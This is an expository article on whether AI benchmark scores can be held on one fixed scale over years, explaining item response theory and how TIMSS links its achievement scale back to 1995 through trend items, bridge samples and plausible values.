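# Can AI capability scores be kept on one fixed scale over years, as TIMSS does for school achievement?

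## What it takes to compare scores from different tests

The percentage of correct answers depends on both the test-taker and the questions. Someone who scores 80% on this year's test and 70% on a harder one next year may have improved, slipped or stayed the same, and it is impossible to tell which from the two percentages alone. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a reference chapter on educational testing, explains that a count of right answers is specific to one form of a test, with its particular items (single questions or tasks) and their difficulty. Programmes that test year after year therefore convert counts into scores on a separate scale, which they have to hold steady while the questions change.

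TIMSS, the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study, tests samples of pupils in the fourth and eighth grades. Its 2023 round was the eighth, completing 28 years of trends (von Davier, Fishbein and Kennedy, 2024, *TIMSS 2023 Technical Report*). A chapter of that report, *Developing Achievement Instruments* (2024), cites the maxim, "If you want to measure change, do not change the measure." TIMSS can follow it only in part, because each cycle needs some new items that suit current learning goals.

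AI researchers face a similar problem with benchmarks, the sets of tasks they use to score and compare AI models. Once the leading models all score near the maximum on a benchmark, it no longer separates them (saturation), and researchers replace it with a harder one. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) argues that benchmarks are tests in the sense used in psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing, with the models as test-takers and the benchmark questions as items. On this view, a leaderboard of accuracies scores the models but does not yet measure anything, because nobody has established how the accuracies relate to an underlying ability.

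### A curve for each item

Item response theory, or IRT, separates the test-taker's part in a result from the item's part. Its two-parameter model gives the probability P that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and exp is the exponential function. When θ and b are equal, P is one half. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply P rises as ability passes difficulty, so an item with a high a sharply separates test-takers just above b from those just below it.

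The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The natural logarithm of the odds equals a(θ − b). The unit of θ and b is the logit, and when a is 1, each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. One extra logit therefore raises a 50% chance of success by 23 percentage points, to 73%, but a 95% chance by only three, to 98%. As Moses notes, a perfect score has no maximum-likelihood estimate of ability, because the test has put no upper limit on how able the test-taker is.

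In *TIMSS Achievement Scaling Methodology*, Bezirhan and von Davier trace the S-shape to Louis Thurstone, who in 1925 plotted the share of children succeeding at various tasks against their age and found rising curves of roughly this form.

Multiple-choice items need an allowance for luck, since even the weakest test-taker gets some of them right. The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, usually called the guessing parameter:

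P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For a four-option item with blind guessing, c is about 0.25, and a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty answers correctly about 62% of the time. Fishbein, Yin and Bezirhan (2024) explain in *TIMSS 2023 Achievement Scaling Implementation* that easy or weakly discriminating items provide too little information to estimate c well. TIMSS now tries the two-parameter model first on new multiple-choice items and adds c only where the fit is poor.

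The curve lets us compare scores from tests of different difficulty. Suppose every item on the first year's test has difficulty 0, every item on the second year's test has difficulty 1, and a is 1 throughout. Model X scores 80% on the first test, and a year later Model Y scores 70% on the second. The log-odds of 80% are 1.39, so X has an ability of 1.39. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85, and adding the extra difficulty of the second test gives Y an ability of 1.85.

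| | Ability (logits) | First test (b = 0) | Second test (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1.39 | 80%, observed | 60%, predicted |
| Model Y | 1.85 | 86%, predicted | 70%, observed |

Y is the stronger model despite its lower percentage, but this conclusion depends on the second test being one logit harder than the first. If it were less than 0.54 logits harder, X would be the stronger model. A real testing programme has to estimate this gap, which the example assumed.

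### The zero and the unit are free

If we multiply every ability and difficulty in the example by 100 and add 500, and divide every discrimination by 100, the percentages in the table don't change. Model X's ability becomes 639 and Model Y's becomes 685, the difficulties of the two tests become 500 and 600, and a becomes 0.01.

Hanson and Beguin (1999), in *Separate Versus Concurrent Estimation of IRT Item Parameters*, give the general rule. Take any positive number A and any number B, and set

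θ′ = Aθ + B, b′ = Ab + B, a′ = a/A.

Then a′(θ′ − b′) = (a/A)(Aθ − Ab) = a(θ − b). B disappears in the subtraction and A cancels, so the probabilities are identical, with or without a guessing parameter. More data cannot determine A and B, because every choice of them fits any set of answers equally well.

A convention must therefore fix both the zero and the unit of the scale. Estimation software commonly sets the mean ability of the group under analysis to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. TIMSS set the mean to 500 and the standard deviation to 100, using the results of the countries that took part in 1995. A convention can also be based on the test items. For example, *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which puts a language model's relevance judgments for different queries on one scale, sets the average difficulty of its criteria to 0 and fixes the sum of their discriminations. The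 Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale for AI models, also needs a convention, because it uses a similar S-shaped curve from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

The convention does not guarantee that equal distances on the scale are equal amounts of ability. The 46 points between X and Y stand for the same ratio of odds as 46 points anywhere else on the scale. It is a further claim that they also stand for the same amount of mathematics, or of capability. Moses reports continuing disagreement about this claim, and finds it harder to defend for the two- and three-parameter models than for the simpler Rasch model, in which all items discriminate equally. The claim is needed to show that AI progress has sped up, and not merely continued.

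### Anchoring once, linking every time

A programme anchors its scale once, by fixing the zero and the unit. Whenever the test changes, the programme has to link the new test, which means placing its results on the existing scale.

Software sets a new zero and unit in every run, so scores from separate runs are not on the same scale. *IRT Equating using mirt*, an online textbook chapter by Briggs, shows the effect with simulated data. Two groups of 500 students each took a 20-item test, and the two tests had ten items in common. Briggs gave the second group a mean ability half a logit higher than the first and a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1. When the groups were analysed separately, both had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between them disappeared. If each year's AI models set their own zero, the average model would likewise score 0 every year, and the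 scores would not show progress.

Briggs then linked the tests through the ten common items. Depending on the method, the second group's estimated mean was between 0.45 and 0.58, near the true 0.5, but its estimated standard deviation was between 0.51 and 0.71, well below the true 0.8. This was a single simulated data set, and Briggs warns that so few items and students give noisy links. Even so, it shows that a link can get the zero about right and still distort the unit.

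The countries that took part in 1995 set the original meaning of 500 on the TIMSS scale, but its meaning in 2023 also depends on every link between successive tests since then.

### Where a link comes from

Two tests can be linked only if they share items or test-takers. With common items, two different groups answer some of the same questions, and their results on those questions show how far apart the groups are in ability. In the example, if Model Y also answered the first year's items and got 86% of them right against X's 80%, the difference in log-odds would put Y 0.46 logits ahead. Any other difference between the two groups' results must then come from the difficulty of the remaining items. Testing specialists often call the common items an "anchor test".

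With common test-takers, the same people or models take both tests. If Model X scores 80% on the first test and 60% on the second, the second must be about one logit harder, because the model's ability has not changed. Moses points out that this design works with relatively small samples if fatigue, learning and test order do not affect the results. This is hard to arrange with schoolchildren, but AI developers can run the same model on both tests. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models as the common test-takers to put separately calibrated parts of a large benchmark on one scale.

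Either kind of link takes planning. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence on AI progress, recommends deliberately choosing common systems or items from across the earlier score range and across model families. It also warns against joining successive versions of a leaderboard end to end.

### Two ways to compute it

Concurrent calibration pools the answers from both tests and estimates all the items in one run, with a single difficulty and discrimination for each item the tests share. The run has its own zero and unit, so a linear transformation is then needed to put the results on the established scale. TIMSS calibrates each cycle together with the one before in this way, and Fishbein and colleagues describe the 2023 results as connected to 1995 through "a chain of linkages".

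Fixed-parameter calibration holds the old items at their established values and estimates only the new ones. This puts the new items and new test-takers directly on the old scale, without a later transformation. *Multiple Group IRT Fixed-Parameter Estimation for Maintaining an Established Ability Scale* (Kim and Kolen, 2016) used a simulation to compare this method with concurrent estimation followed by a transformation, and with separate runs joined by a chain of transformations. Fixing the old items gave the most accurate results. In a chain, each transformation adds its own error, so the test furthest from the original scale has the errors from all of them. Fixed-parameter calibration, however, passes errors in the old items' values into the new estimates, whether those values were wrong from the start or became wrong later.

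Hanson and Beguin found that concurrent estimation produced less error than separate estimation more often than not, but they thought the evidence was too weak to justify abandoning separate estimation. Separate estimation also gives two estimates for each common item, and Briggs compares these pairs to look for items that have changed between groups or years.

### What must stay the same

Every method that links tests through common items assumes invariance, meaning that a common item has the same difficulty and discrimination in every group and year. In Bezirhan and von Davier's version of this condition for TIMSS, pupils with the same proficiency must have the same chance of answering an item correctly, regardless of their country or any other characteristic.

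Suppose that ten common items each become 0.3 logits easier for reasons unrelated to ability, such as teachers drilling them or, for AI models, the items entering the training data (contamination). The calculation then overestimates every new test-taker's ability by 0.3 logits. If only two items had shifted, they would stand out against the other eight, but when all ten shift equally, no statistic computed from them can distinguish the shift from real progress. Detecting such a shift requires outside evidence, such as a second set of items that nobody could have seen.

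Common test-takers carry a matching condition, namely that their ability is the same on both occasions.

Invariance also limits how strong a link between two tests can be. Moses reserves the word "equating" for the strongest kind, which makes scores from the two tests interchangeable. For equating, the tests must measure the same thing under the same conditions with equally high reliability, and the conversion must be the same whichever group of test-takers supplies the data. Moses treats these requirements as goals that real tests meet imperfectly. Tests that differ in content can still be linked, but the conversion then depends on which group supplied the data. Many pairs of AI benchmarks can only be linked in this weaker way. For example, MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*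 does not assume that the two measure the same thing, because MMLU-Pro changed the content, the answer options and the reasoning demands.

### Standing in a group, or ability to do a task

Even a perfectly linked score can be interpreted in two ways. It can be compared with the average of a reference group. If that average is 500, Model Y's 685 is 185 points higher, which shows how Y compares with the group but not what Y can do. The score can also be interpreted through the test items. In the rescaled example, 685 means Y has a 70% chance of success on items of difficulty 600, and a reader can look at those items to see what kind of tasks they are.

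The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of American pupils, uses the second, item-based meaning when it publishes item maps. These maps place each sample question at the score where pupils have a set chance of success, which is 74% for multiple-choice questions and 65% for questions with written answers. Moses is more doubtful about the next step, in which experts turn the maps into general statements of what pupils at each level know, and cites critics who find this too subjective. For AI, the item-based meaning is probably more useful. A group of AI models goes out of date within a year or so, and knowing that a current model scores well above the average model of 2023 does little to help someone decide what it can be trusted to do.

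The curve seems to suit AI data. In the *Conclusion* to its online textbook on AI measurement, the Stanford AIMS Lab reports that the Rasch and two-parameter models fit benchmark results well. In the same chapter, it lists outdated difficulty estimates among the problems that the field "has barely begun to address". It is therefore still an open question whether enough common items or common models stay stable across benchmark versions and model generations for a score to keep its meaning over years.

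## How TIMSS fixed its 1995 scale and carries it forward

TIMSS has four main scales, one for each subject (mathematics and science) in each grade (fourth and eighth). It fixed each scale separately, so 520 in fourth-grade mathematics is a different achievement from 520 in eighth-grade mathematics, and subtracting a fourth-grade score from an eighth-grade score does not show how much pupils learn between the two grades.

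### The 1995 convention

Fishbein and colleagues state the convention as a mean of 500 for the 1995 national averages and a standard deviation of 100, which leaves it unclear whether the 100 refers to pupils' scores or to countries' averages. The technical report that TIMSS published on the 1995 study shows that it is the standard deviation of pupils' scores. For the older of the two age groups, TIMSS combined the seventh and eighth graders of 40 countries, leaving out South Africa and the Philippines. Each country had the same weight, except that Kuwait and Israel, which had tested only one grade, counted half. In mathematics, the combined group had a mean ability of 0.215 logits and a standard deviation of 1.105 logits. TIMSS converted each pupil's ability θ with the formula

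score = 500 + 100 × (θ − 0.215) / 1.105

A pupil at 0.215 logits scored 500, and a pupil at 1.320 logits, one standard deviation higher, scored 600.

National averages vary much less than the scores of individual pupils. Yamamoto and Kulick's *Scaling Methodology and Procedures for the TIMSS Mathematics and Science Scales* lists the 1995 eighth-grade mathematics averages of 22 countries, from 418 for Iran to 609 for Singapore. The standard deviation of these averages is about 43 points.

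### The rescaling for 1999

Those 22 averages come from a later re-analysis of the 1995 data, not from the results TIMSS first published. The original analysis used the simpler Rasch model. For the 1999 cycle, TIMSS changed to the two- and three-parameter models, which fit the items better. Yamamoto and Kulick describe how TIMSS then re-estimated the 1995 data with the new models to put both cycles on one scale. The re-estimation used random samples of 600 eighth graders from each of 37 countries and 300 from Israel.

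TIMSS also removed seventh graders from the reference group, because the 1999 study tested only eighth graders. It set the mean score of the 1995 eighth graders to 500 and their standard deviation to 100. Eighth graders know more mathematics than seventh graders, so 500 now represented a somewhat higher level of ability, and the 1995 eighth-grade averages came out slightly lower than before. Yamamoto and Kulick warn against comparing the original scores with the rescaled ones. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the US federal agency that publishes the American results, cited the rescaling as the reason its 1995 data were not online.

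Today's eighth-grade scale therefore rests on a version of the 1995 results that TIMSS produced four years later. TIMSS could produce this version only because it had kept the pupils' answers to individual items, since it could not have fitted a new model to the published averages alone.

### Why 500 is not the current average

The average of the participating countries can move away from 500 when different countries take part, even if no pupil's ability changes. The average of all countries in 1995 was 500 by definition, but the 22 countries in Yamamoto and Kulick's list averaged 519 that year. These 22 had met the sampling rules and also took part in 1999, and on the whole they scored higher than the countries that dropped out.

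New participants can pull the average the other way. In 1999, half of the eighth graders scored below 479 in mathematics, according to Gonzalez, Galia and colleagues in *Reporting Student Achievement in Mathematics and Science*. In fourth-grade mathematics, the countries that TIMSS used to link 2019 with 2023 averaged about 528 in 2019. A country that scores 510 is therefore above the 1995 reference point but may well be below the average of the countries tested with it.

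### Booklets and trend items in 2023

The 2023 cycle was the first for which TIMSS developed the whole test in digital form. Each subject and grade had 14 blocks of items, eight from 2019 and six new. Fourth graders had 36 minutes for each subject and eighth graders 45, far too little time for all 14 blocks, so each pupil received a booklet with only some of them. The booklets overlapped. If one contains blocks A and B and another contains B and C, block B connects A with C, even though no pupil answered both A and C. TIMSS assigned the booklets at random, so the blocks a pupil received did not depend on the pupil's ability.

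Rotating the blocks also lets TIMSS check whether an item's position in the booklet matters. Gonzalez, Galia and Li report in *Scaling Methods and Procedures for the TIMSS 2003 Mathematics and Science Scales* that it did in 2003, when some pupils in every country ran out of time before the end of each half of the booklet. Because the same question differed in difficulty when it appeared in one of those late positions, TIMSS treated it there as a separate item.

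The trend items, which stay unchanged from one cycle to the next, provide the link between 2019 and 2023. Fishbein and colleagues give these numbers for fourth-grade mathematics:

| Content | Only in 2019 | In both cycles | Only in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 43 | 40 | 54 |
| Measurement and geometry | 29 | 23 | 26 |
| Data | 15 | 21 | 19 |
| Total | 87 | 84 | 99 |

The 84 trend items made up 46% of the 2023 test. They exclude one of the eight repeated blocks because it was added as an experiment in 2019 and TIMSS had not used it for the main scale. The content of the trend items is close to that of the whole test, with 48% of them about number, compared with 51% of all the 2023 items.

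Without this balance, the measured trend could be wrong. Suppose all the trend items were about number, and pupils had improved in number but not in geometry. The link would show a large improvement in mathematics. The new geometry items could not correct it, because they have no earlier results, and the calculation would classify them as difficult.

The first link, between 1995 and 1999, had fewer common items. Only 48 of the 163 mathematics items in the 1999 test had also been in the 1995 test. Yamamoto and Kulick considered this enough for mathematics as a whole but not for its separate content areas, so TIMSS reported no trends in algebra or geometry.

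### Estimating both cycles together

TIMSS next analysed the 2019 and 2023 answers together, a method called concurrent calibration. At fourth grade, 37 countries contributed data, 25 of them from both cycles. The model holds each item's properties constant across countries and years, but allows each country its own distribution of ability. If students do worse on the trend items in 2023 than in 2019, the drop therefore appears as lower ability rather than as harder items.

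Within each cycle, TIMSS weighted every country equally when estimating the item parameters. Countries test very different numbers of pupils, so without the weights, those with the largest samples would have the most influence on the estimates of item difficulty. In 2003, TIMSS instead balanced the countries by drawing 1,000 pupils at random from each country in each cycle.

TIMSS checks the assumption that trend items have not changed. For each trend item, it plots the success rate at each level of ability separately for the 2019 and 2023 data, and compares both plots with the fitted curve. If an item has become easier for reasons unrelated to ability, the two plots differ. All the items in the 2023 calibration met the criteria for fit. A shift common to all the trend items would not show up in these plots either.

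### Plausible values

After calibration has estimated the properties of the items, TIMSS estimates the pupils' abilities. Each pupil answers only a few blocks, so their ability could lie anywhere in a range. TIMSS uses the pupil's answers and questionnaire responses to calculate how likely each ability is, then draws five values at random from that distribution, called plausible values. For a pupil whose most likely ability is 0.3 logits, the five might be 0.1, 0.7, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5.

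TIMSS adds random noise to each pupil's best estimate because best estimates from a short test lie too close to the average. Suppose that the true standard deviation of ability in a country is 1 logit, and that each pupil's own distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of the best estimates and the variance of each pupil's distribution add up to the true variance, so the best estimates have a variance of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and a standard deviation of only 0.87. The random draws restore the missing variance, so the plausible values have a standard deviation of 1 again. A scale whose unit is a standard deviation needs this correction, because too small a spread would distort the unit.

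The questionnaire responses make comparisons between groups more accurate, but they make plausible values unsuitable as marks for individual pupils. Bezirhan and von Davier point out that two pupils with identical answers will probably get different plausible values if their backgrounds differ. TIMSS estimates the relationship between background and achievement separately in each country because parents' education, for example, may predict achievement more strongly in some countries than in others.

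An analyst calculates a national average five times, once with each set of plausible values, and takes the mean of the results. The spread among the results adds to the uncertainty of the average. In Yamamoto and Kulick's formula, the total variance is the average sampling variance plus 1.2 times the variance among the five results. For the 2019 average of the trend countries in fourth-grade mathematics, the five results range from 527.3 to 528.4, and this spread contributes a standard error of about half a point. In 1995 the differences were so small that TIMSS used only the first plausible value.

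### From logits to TIMSS points

After the joint run, the 2019 pupils have two sets of results, those published after the 2019 cycle in TIMSS points and those from the new run in logits. Because both sets come from the same pupils and the same answers, TIMSS uses the straight-line conversion that gives the new results the same mean and standard deviation as the published ones.

For the first plausible value in fourth-grade mathematics, the published results have a mean of 527.906 and a standard deviation of 88.226. In the new run, the mean is −0.00622 logits and the standard deviation 1.04252 logits. The conversion is then

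slope = 88.226 / 1.04252 = 84.628

intercept = 527.906 − 84.628 × (−0.00622) = 528.433

score = 528.433 + 84.628 × θ

TIMSS applies this formula to the 2023 pupils. A plausible value of 0.5 logits becomes 528.433 + 42.314, or about 570.7 points. Each of the five plausible values has its own slope and intercept, and the other four formulas turn 0.5 logits into scores between 570.0 and 571.0.

The slope and intercept come from the 2019 pupils alone, so the 2023 average can rise or fall. For example, if the same countries had a mean of −0.10 logits in 2023, their average would be 520.0 points, a decline of 7.9.

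The slope also differs from scale to scale. One logit converts to about 85 points in fourth-grade mathematics, 102 in fourth-grade science and 123 in eighth-grade mathematics. Each run has its own arbitrary logit unit, which the conversion removes, so these differences do not mean that eighth graders vary more or learn faster.

TIMSS compares the two sets of results country by country, because matching the overall mean and standard deviation does not guarantee that each country's results match. In the first link, the two versions of the 1995 eighth-grade mathematics averages differed by at most 1.3 points in 21 of the 22 countries, and by 4.3 points in Iran, the lowest-scoring country. In the 2023 link, most countries' differences were within two points.

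### The chain back to 1995

The slope and intercept for 2023 were determined by the published 2019 results, which came from a joint run of 2019 with 2015. The 2015 results came from a link to 2011, and so on. *Measures of long-term trends in mathematics* (Majoros, Rosén and colleagues, 2021) describes the same procedure for all the cycles up to 2015. Seven links connect the 2023 eighth-grade scores to 1995. There are six for fourth grade, because TIMSS did not test fourth graders in 1999 and linked their 2003 results directly to 1995, using 15 countries.

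No answers from 1995 enter the 2023 calculation, so only the trend items carry the 1995 definition of a point forward.

A comparison between two years therefore depends on the links between those years. Suppose the link between 2015 and 2019 had made all the 2019 scores two points too high. The published mean in the calculation above would be two points too high, and so would the intercept and every 2023 score. The change from 2019 to 2023 would still be correct because both years contain the same error, but the change from 1995 to 2023 would be wrong by two points.

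Fishbein and colleagues explain that TIMSS calibrates only its two most recent cycles together, rather than all of them, so that the results rest on the latest curriculum framework and items. Majoros and colleagues tried a single joint calibration of eight studies from 1964 to 2015 for England, Israel, Japan and the United States. The early studies shared few items with the later ones. Only 18 of the 199 items in the 1980 study returned in 1995. The researchers call their work exploratory and question whether "mathematics" has meant the same thing over several decades. The same doubt applies to TIMSS's chain of two-cycle calibrations, because the content can change a little in every cycle and those changes can add up to a different test.

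### How large the changes are

The American results for 2023 illustrate what counts as a large change. Education Week (2024) reports that the average mathematics score fell by 18 points for fourth graders and 27 points for eighth graders between 2019 and 2023. The fourth-grade decline is about a fifth of the standard deviation among pupils in the trend countries. It equals 0.21 logits in the joint run, which would lower a pupil's chance of success from 50% to 45% on an item with a discrimination of 1.

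Most national averages lie between 400 and 575, according to Khorramdel, Aldrich and Bookbinder in *Using Scale Anchoring to Interpret TIMSS Achievement Results*, so 18 points is about a tenth of that range. It is also many times larger than the typical two-point difference between the published and re-estimated results for 2019.

NCES's *Mathematics and Science Achievement of Fourth-Graders Between 1995 and 2003* found no measurable change in the American averages for either subject over those eight years. NCES's *Mathematics scores of U.S. fourth- and eighth-graders decline on international mathematics* (2024) reports that American science scores also did not change measurably between 2019 and 2023.

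K-12 Dive quotes NCES commissioner Peggy Carr as saying that the latest decline has erased earlier progress, because American mathematics averages in both grades are back at their 1995 levels. That comparison with 1995 depends on six links in fourth grade and seven in eighth grade, whereas the 18-point decline since 2019 depends on only one.

### The International Benchmarks

TIMSS describes what pupils can typically do at four points on each scale: 400 (Low), 475 (Intermediate), 550 (High) and 625 (Advanced). It calls these score levels the International Benchmarks, whereas an AI benchmark is a set of tasks.

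In 1995 and 1999, TIMSS used percentiles to describe the levels reached by the top 10%, top quarter, top half and top three quarters of pupils. Gonzalez, Galia and colleagues report that the national coordinators objected that these levels moved in every cycle because the countries and their results changed. In 2004, TIMSS chose four fixed, equally spaced points close to the 1999 percentiles. In eighth-grade mathematics, for example, the top 10% had begun at 616.

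To attach skills to the four points, TIMSS converts each point back into logits and calculates the chance that a pupil of that ability answers each item correctly. A multiple-choice item belongs to a level if pupils there have at least a 65% chance of answering correctly and pupils at the next lower level have less than a 50% chance. Only the first condition applies to the Low level. For items with written answers, where guessing hardly helps, a 50% chance is enough.

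The table shows how this works for an invented two-parameter multiple-choice item with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of −0.5 logits. The logits come from the formula for the first plausible value. The last column gives the number of real items TIMSS assigned to each level.

| Level | Score | Logits | Chance on the invented item | Grade 4 mathematics items, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | −1.52 | 27% | 20 |
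| Intermediate | 475 | −0.63 | 47% | 37 |
| High | 550 | 0.25 | 68% | 65 |
| Advanced | 625 | 1.14 | 84% | 62 |

The invented item belongs to the High level because the chance of success is above 65% at that level and below 50% at the level beneath it. Some items separate the levels less well. Neighbouring levels are 0.89 logits apart, so a two-parameter item needs a discrimination above about 0.7 for its success rate to rise from below 50% to 65% between them. TIMSS therefore also accepts multiple-choice items that nearly meet the rule, so that weakly discriminating items can still contribute to the descriptions. Eight of the fourth-grade mathematics items in 2023 were too difficult even for the Advanced level.

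Subject experts then summarise what each item requires and combine the summaries into a description of each level. They revise the descriptions in every cycle because the items change, so the skills attached to the four fixed scores can shift. Khorramdel and colleagues compared the levels of the trend items in 2019 and 2023 and found that 81% of the fourth-grade mathematics items had kept the same level. The other 19% had moved, although the questions were the same. Small changes in an item's estimated curve can move it to another level when it is close to a cut-off.

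The cut-offs are a matter of choice. When TIMSS first mapped items onto its scale in 1995, it placed each item at the score where a pupil has a 65% chance of answering it correctly, because it considered 50% too weak a sign of mastery. Using 65% instead of 50% moved every eighth-grade mathematics item 56 points up the scale.

Readers can easily take the descriptions more literally than these rules allow. The Hechinger Report wrote that 13% of American fourth graders in 2023, up from 7% in 2019, "could not" do basic arithmetic such as adding and subtracting numbers of up to three digits. The share of pupils below the lowest benchmark did rise. But a pupil at 395 is almost as likely to answer any item correctly as a pupil at 405, and many pupils just below the benchmark would answer most of the basic questions correctly.

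## What happens to trends in human testing when the test changes

A chain of links measures change correctly only if the difficulty of the trend items doesn't change. There was good reason to doubt this in TIMSS 2019, when about half of the countries moved from paper to computer. If a question is harder on a screen, pupils will do worse on it without knowing any less mathematics, and the usual calculation will show a decline. AI benchmarks have the same problem when developers change the software that runs them.

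### The pilot of 2017

TIMSS looked for such a "mode effect" two years in advance. *The TIMSS 2019 Item Equivalence Study* (Fishbein, Martin and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot in 25 countries in which each pupil took one full test on paper and another on a computer or tablet, within two days. Half began with paper and half with the computer, so practice and tiredness would affect both versions equally. No pupil saw the same question twice. Because the same pupils took both versions, any average difference in scores had to come from the versions. The analysis covered 16,894 fourth graders and 9,164 eighth graders.

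TIMSS had copied the paper items onto the screen as closely as it could, and about 80% of them looked essentially identical. But fractions were awkward to enter on the on-screen number pad, and as many as half the pupils gave no answer on a few items that needed a lot of scrolling. The researchers set aside 53 of the 419 items as clearly not equivalent.

The remaining items were still harder on a screen than on paper. To express the difference in TIMSS points, the researchers estimated the item properties from the paper answers and used them to score both the paper and the screen answers, so that a harder format would show up as lower ability. On a screen, pupils appeared to lose 14 points in mathematics in both grades, 8 points in fourth-grade science and 7 in eighth-grade science.

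Fourteen points is about a quarter of what pupils gain in a year of primary school and half of what they gain in a year of middle school. It is also nearly as large as the 18-point fall in American fourth-grade mathematics scores between 2019 and 2023. Without a correction, the countries that switched to computers would have seemed to decline seriously.

The change of format moved the zero of the scale without changing its unit, since the spread of scores was almost the same in both versions. Scores on the two versions had a correlation of at least 0.96. Gender, books at home and confidence with computers together explained less than 2% of the variation in the effect of the format change. A uniform shift is the easiest kind to correct, although this one would not have been detectable from the trend items alone.

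### The bridge samples of 2019

TIMSS could not take the correction directly from the pilot, because the pilot's schools were not random samples and TIMSS later improved the software. It therefore measured the effect again during the main study. Countries that switched tested their usual sample of about 4,000 pupils per grade on computers, and those with results from 2015 also tested another 1,500 pupils on paper. The eight paper booklets consisted entirely of trend items, and six were exact copies of 2015 booklets, according to *Implementing the TIMSS 2019 Scaling Methodology* by Foy, Fishbein and colleagues. The countries drew the two samples to be randomly equivalent, so both groups should have had the same average ability.

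TIMSS used these paper samples, which it calls the bridge, to link the 2019 results to 2015 in two steps. First, the trend items connected the 2019 paper answers to the 2015 answers in the usual way, since both were on paper. Then the equivalent groups connected the 2019 computer answers to the 2019 paper answers. TIMSS kept the item properties from the paper data and added a small constant adjustment for each subject and grade, the same in every country. It had used a similar two-step link in 2007, after a major change to its booklets.

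Von Davier, Foy and colleagues compared the two groups' success rates on the trend items that proved equivalent in the two formats, which were between 80% and 91% of the total (*Examining eTIMSS Country Differences Between eTIMSS Data and Bridge Data*). The table shows their results beside the pilot's. Positive numbers mean that pupils did better on paper.

| | Pilot, TIMSS points | Pilot, percentage points correct | 2019, percentage points correct | 2019, TIMSS points left after correction |
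|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 mathematics | 14 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Grade 4 science | 8 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Grade 8 mathematics | 14 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2 |
| Grade 8 science | 7 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3 |

The effect was again larger in mathematics. On average, the correction worked. The differences in the last column have standard errors of 1.2 to 1.8 points, so none is distinguishable from zero.

A constant correction is too small for a country whose pupils lost more than the average from the change of format. After the correction, 12 of the 94 comparisons within countries still showed a significant difference between paper and computer scores, when about five would be expected by chance. Most of the differences were small, but a few could substantially change how much a country appeared to have improved or declined. Georgia scored 463 in fourth-grade mathematics in 2015. In 2019 it scored 482 on computers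 and 505 on paper, a gain of either 19 or 42 points. In eighth-grade science, Hong Kong fell from 546 to 504 on computers but only to 531 on paper.

It is hard to know which of these figures to believe. The paper samples were small, and von Davier and colleagues point out that schools able to test on computers may have differed from the others, for example in family wealth. The gap in Georgia could reflect the format, the choice of schools or both. TIMSS published the computer scores.

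### The reading decline of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) had the same problem in the 1980s, without a bridge. Between 1984 and 1986, its reading scores fell substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly among 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) quoted NAEP's executive director calling the results "a real mystery" and reported that they were apparently the first such abnormal results in the program's 18-year history.

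In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) first ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, which left changes to the assessment as a possible cause. They could not estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data because the old version was used only in 1984 and the new one only in 1986. A real decline in reading and a harder test would have produced the same results.

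NAEP therefore collected new data in its 1988 assessment. A follow-up like this can separate the two explanations if pupils tested in the same year answer the same questions in both the old and new settings, because a difference between the settings cannot then be a decline over time. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the full analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman's (1990) summary in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, the declines probably arose because NAEP had asked the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. A question's context includes the questions around it, its position in the booklet and the time available. Changing any of these can alter the question's difficulty even if the wording stays the same, as TIMSS also found in 2003 with questions near the end of a booklet.

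The new analysis reduced the large drops to a slight decline between 1984 and 1986, followed by a return to the 1984 level in 1988. The decline appeared at all three ages, including among the 13-year-olds, who had at first seemed to improve. The new context had apparently affected the ages differently, so using the same correction for every age would have been wrong. The researchers still described the results as "not fully understood", and NAEP left 1986 out of its published trend.

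The 1990 report ends with the maxim TIMSS now cites about not changing the measure. It also recommends using new items for long-term trends only after they have appeared in two consecutive assessments, which gives analysts at least a chance to check whether an item's difficulty is stable. TIMSS applied the same lesson differently in its 2019 bridge. It changed the measure but kept the old version running alongside the new one for one cycle.

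### How TIMSS checks its links

Comparing each country's re-estimated average with the published one shows how much the results depend on the details of the calculation. When TIMSS re-estimated countries' 2015 averages in the 2019 calibration, the great majority were within one point of the published figures. Only one difference was statistically significant, a rise from 358 to 361 in South Africa's eighth-grade science average.

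The 2023 calibration reproduced the earlier results less closely. Most countries' 2019 averages moved by two points or less, but a few moved by up to four, even though the pupils and their answers had not changed. Fishbein and colleagues attribute the larger differences mainly to a new treatment of omitted answers. TIMSS had counted these as wrong in the 2019 analysis. In the 2023 analysis, it ignored them when estimating the properties of the items, but used a pupil's omissions as separate evidence about that pupil's ability.

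This check would have missed the effect of the move to computers. Without a bridge, the joint calibration would have underestimated the 2019 pupils' ability but still reproduced the 2015 results, so the link would have looked sound.

TIMSS does not include the differences it finds in its published standard errors, which cover the sampling of pupils and the uncertainty of their plausible values. PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, does report a linking error, and includes it in the standard error of a change between two cycles:

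standard error of change = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + L²)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the country's two averages, and L is the linking error. Testing more pupils reduces the first two terms but not the third.

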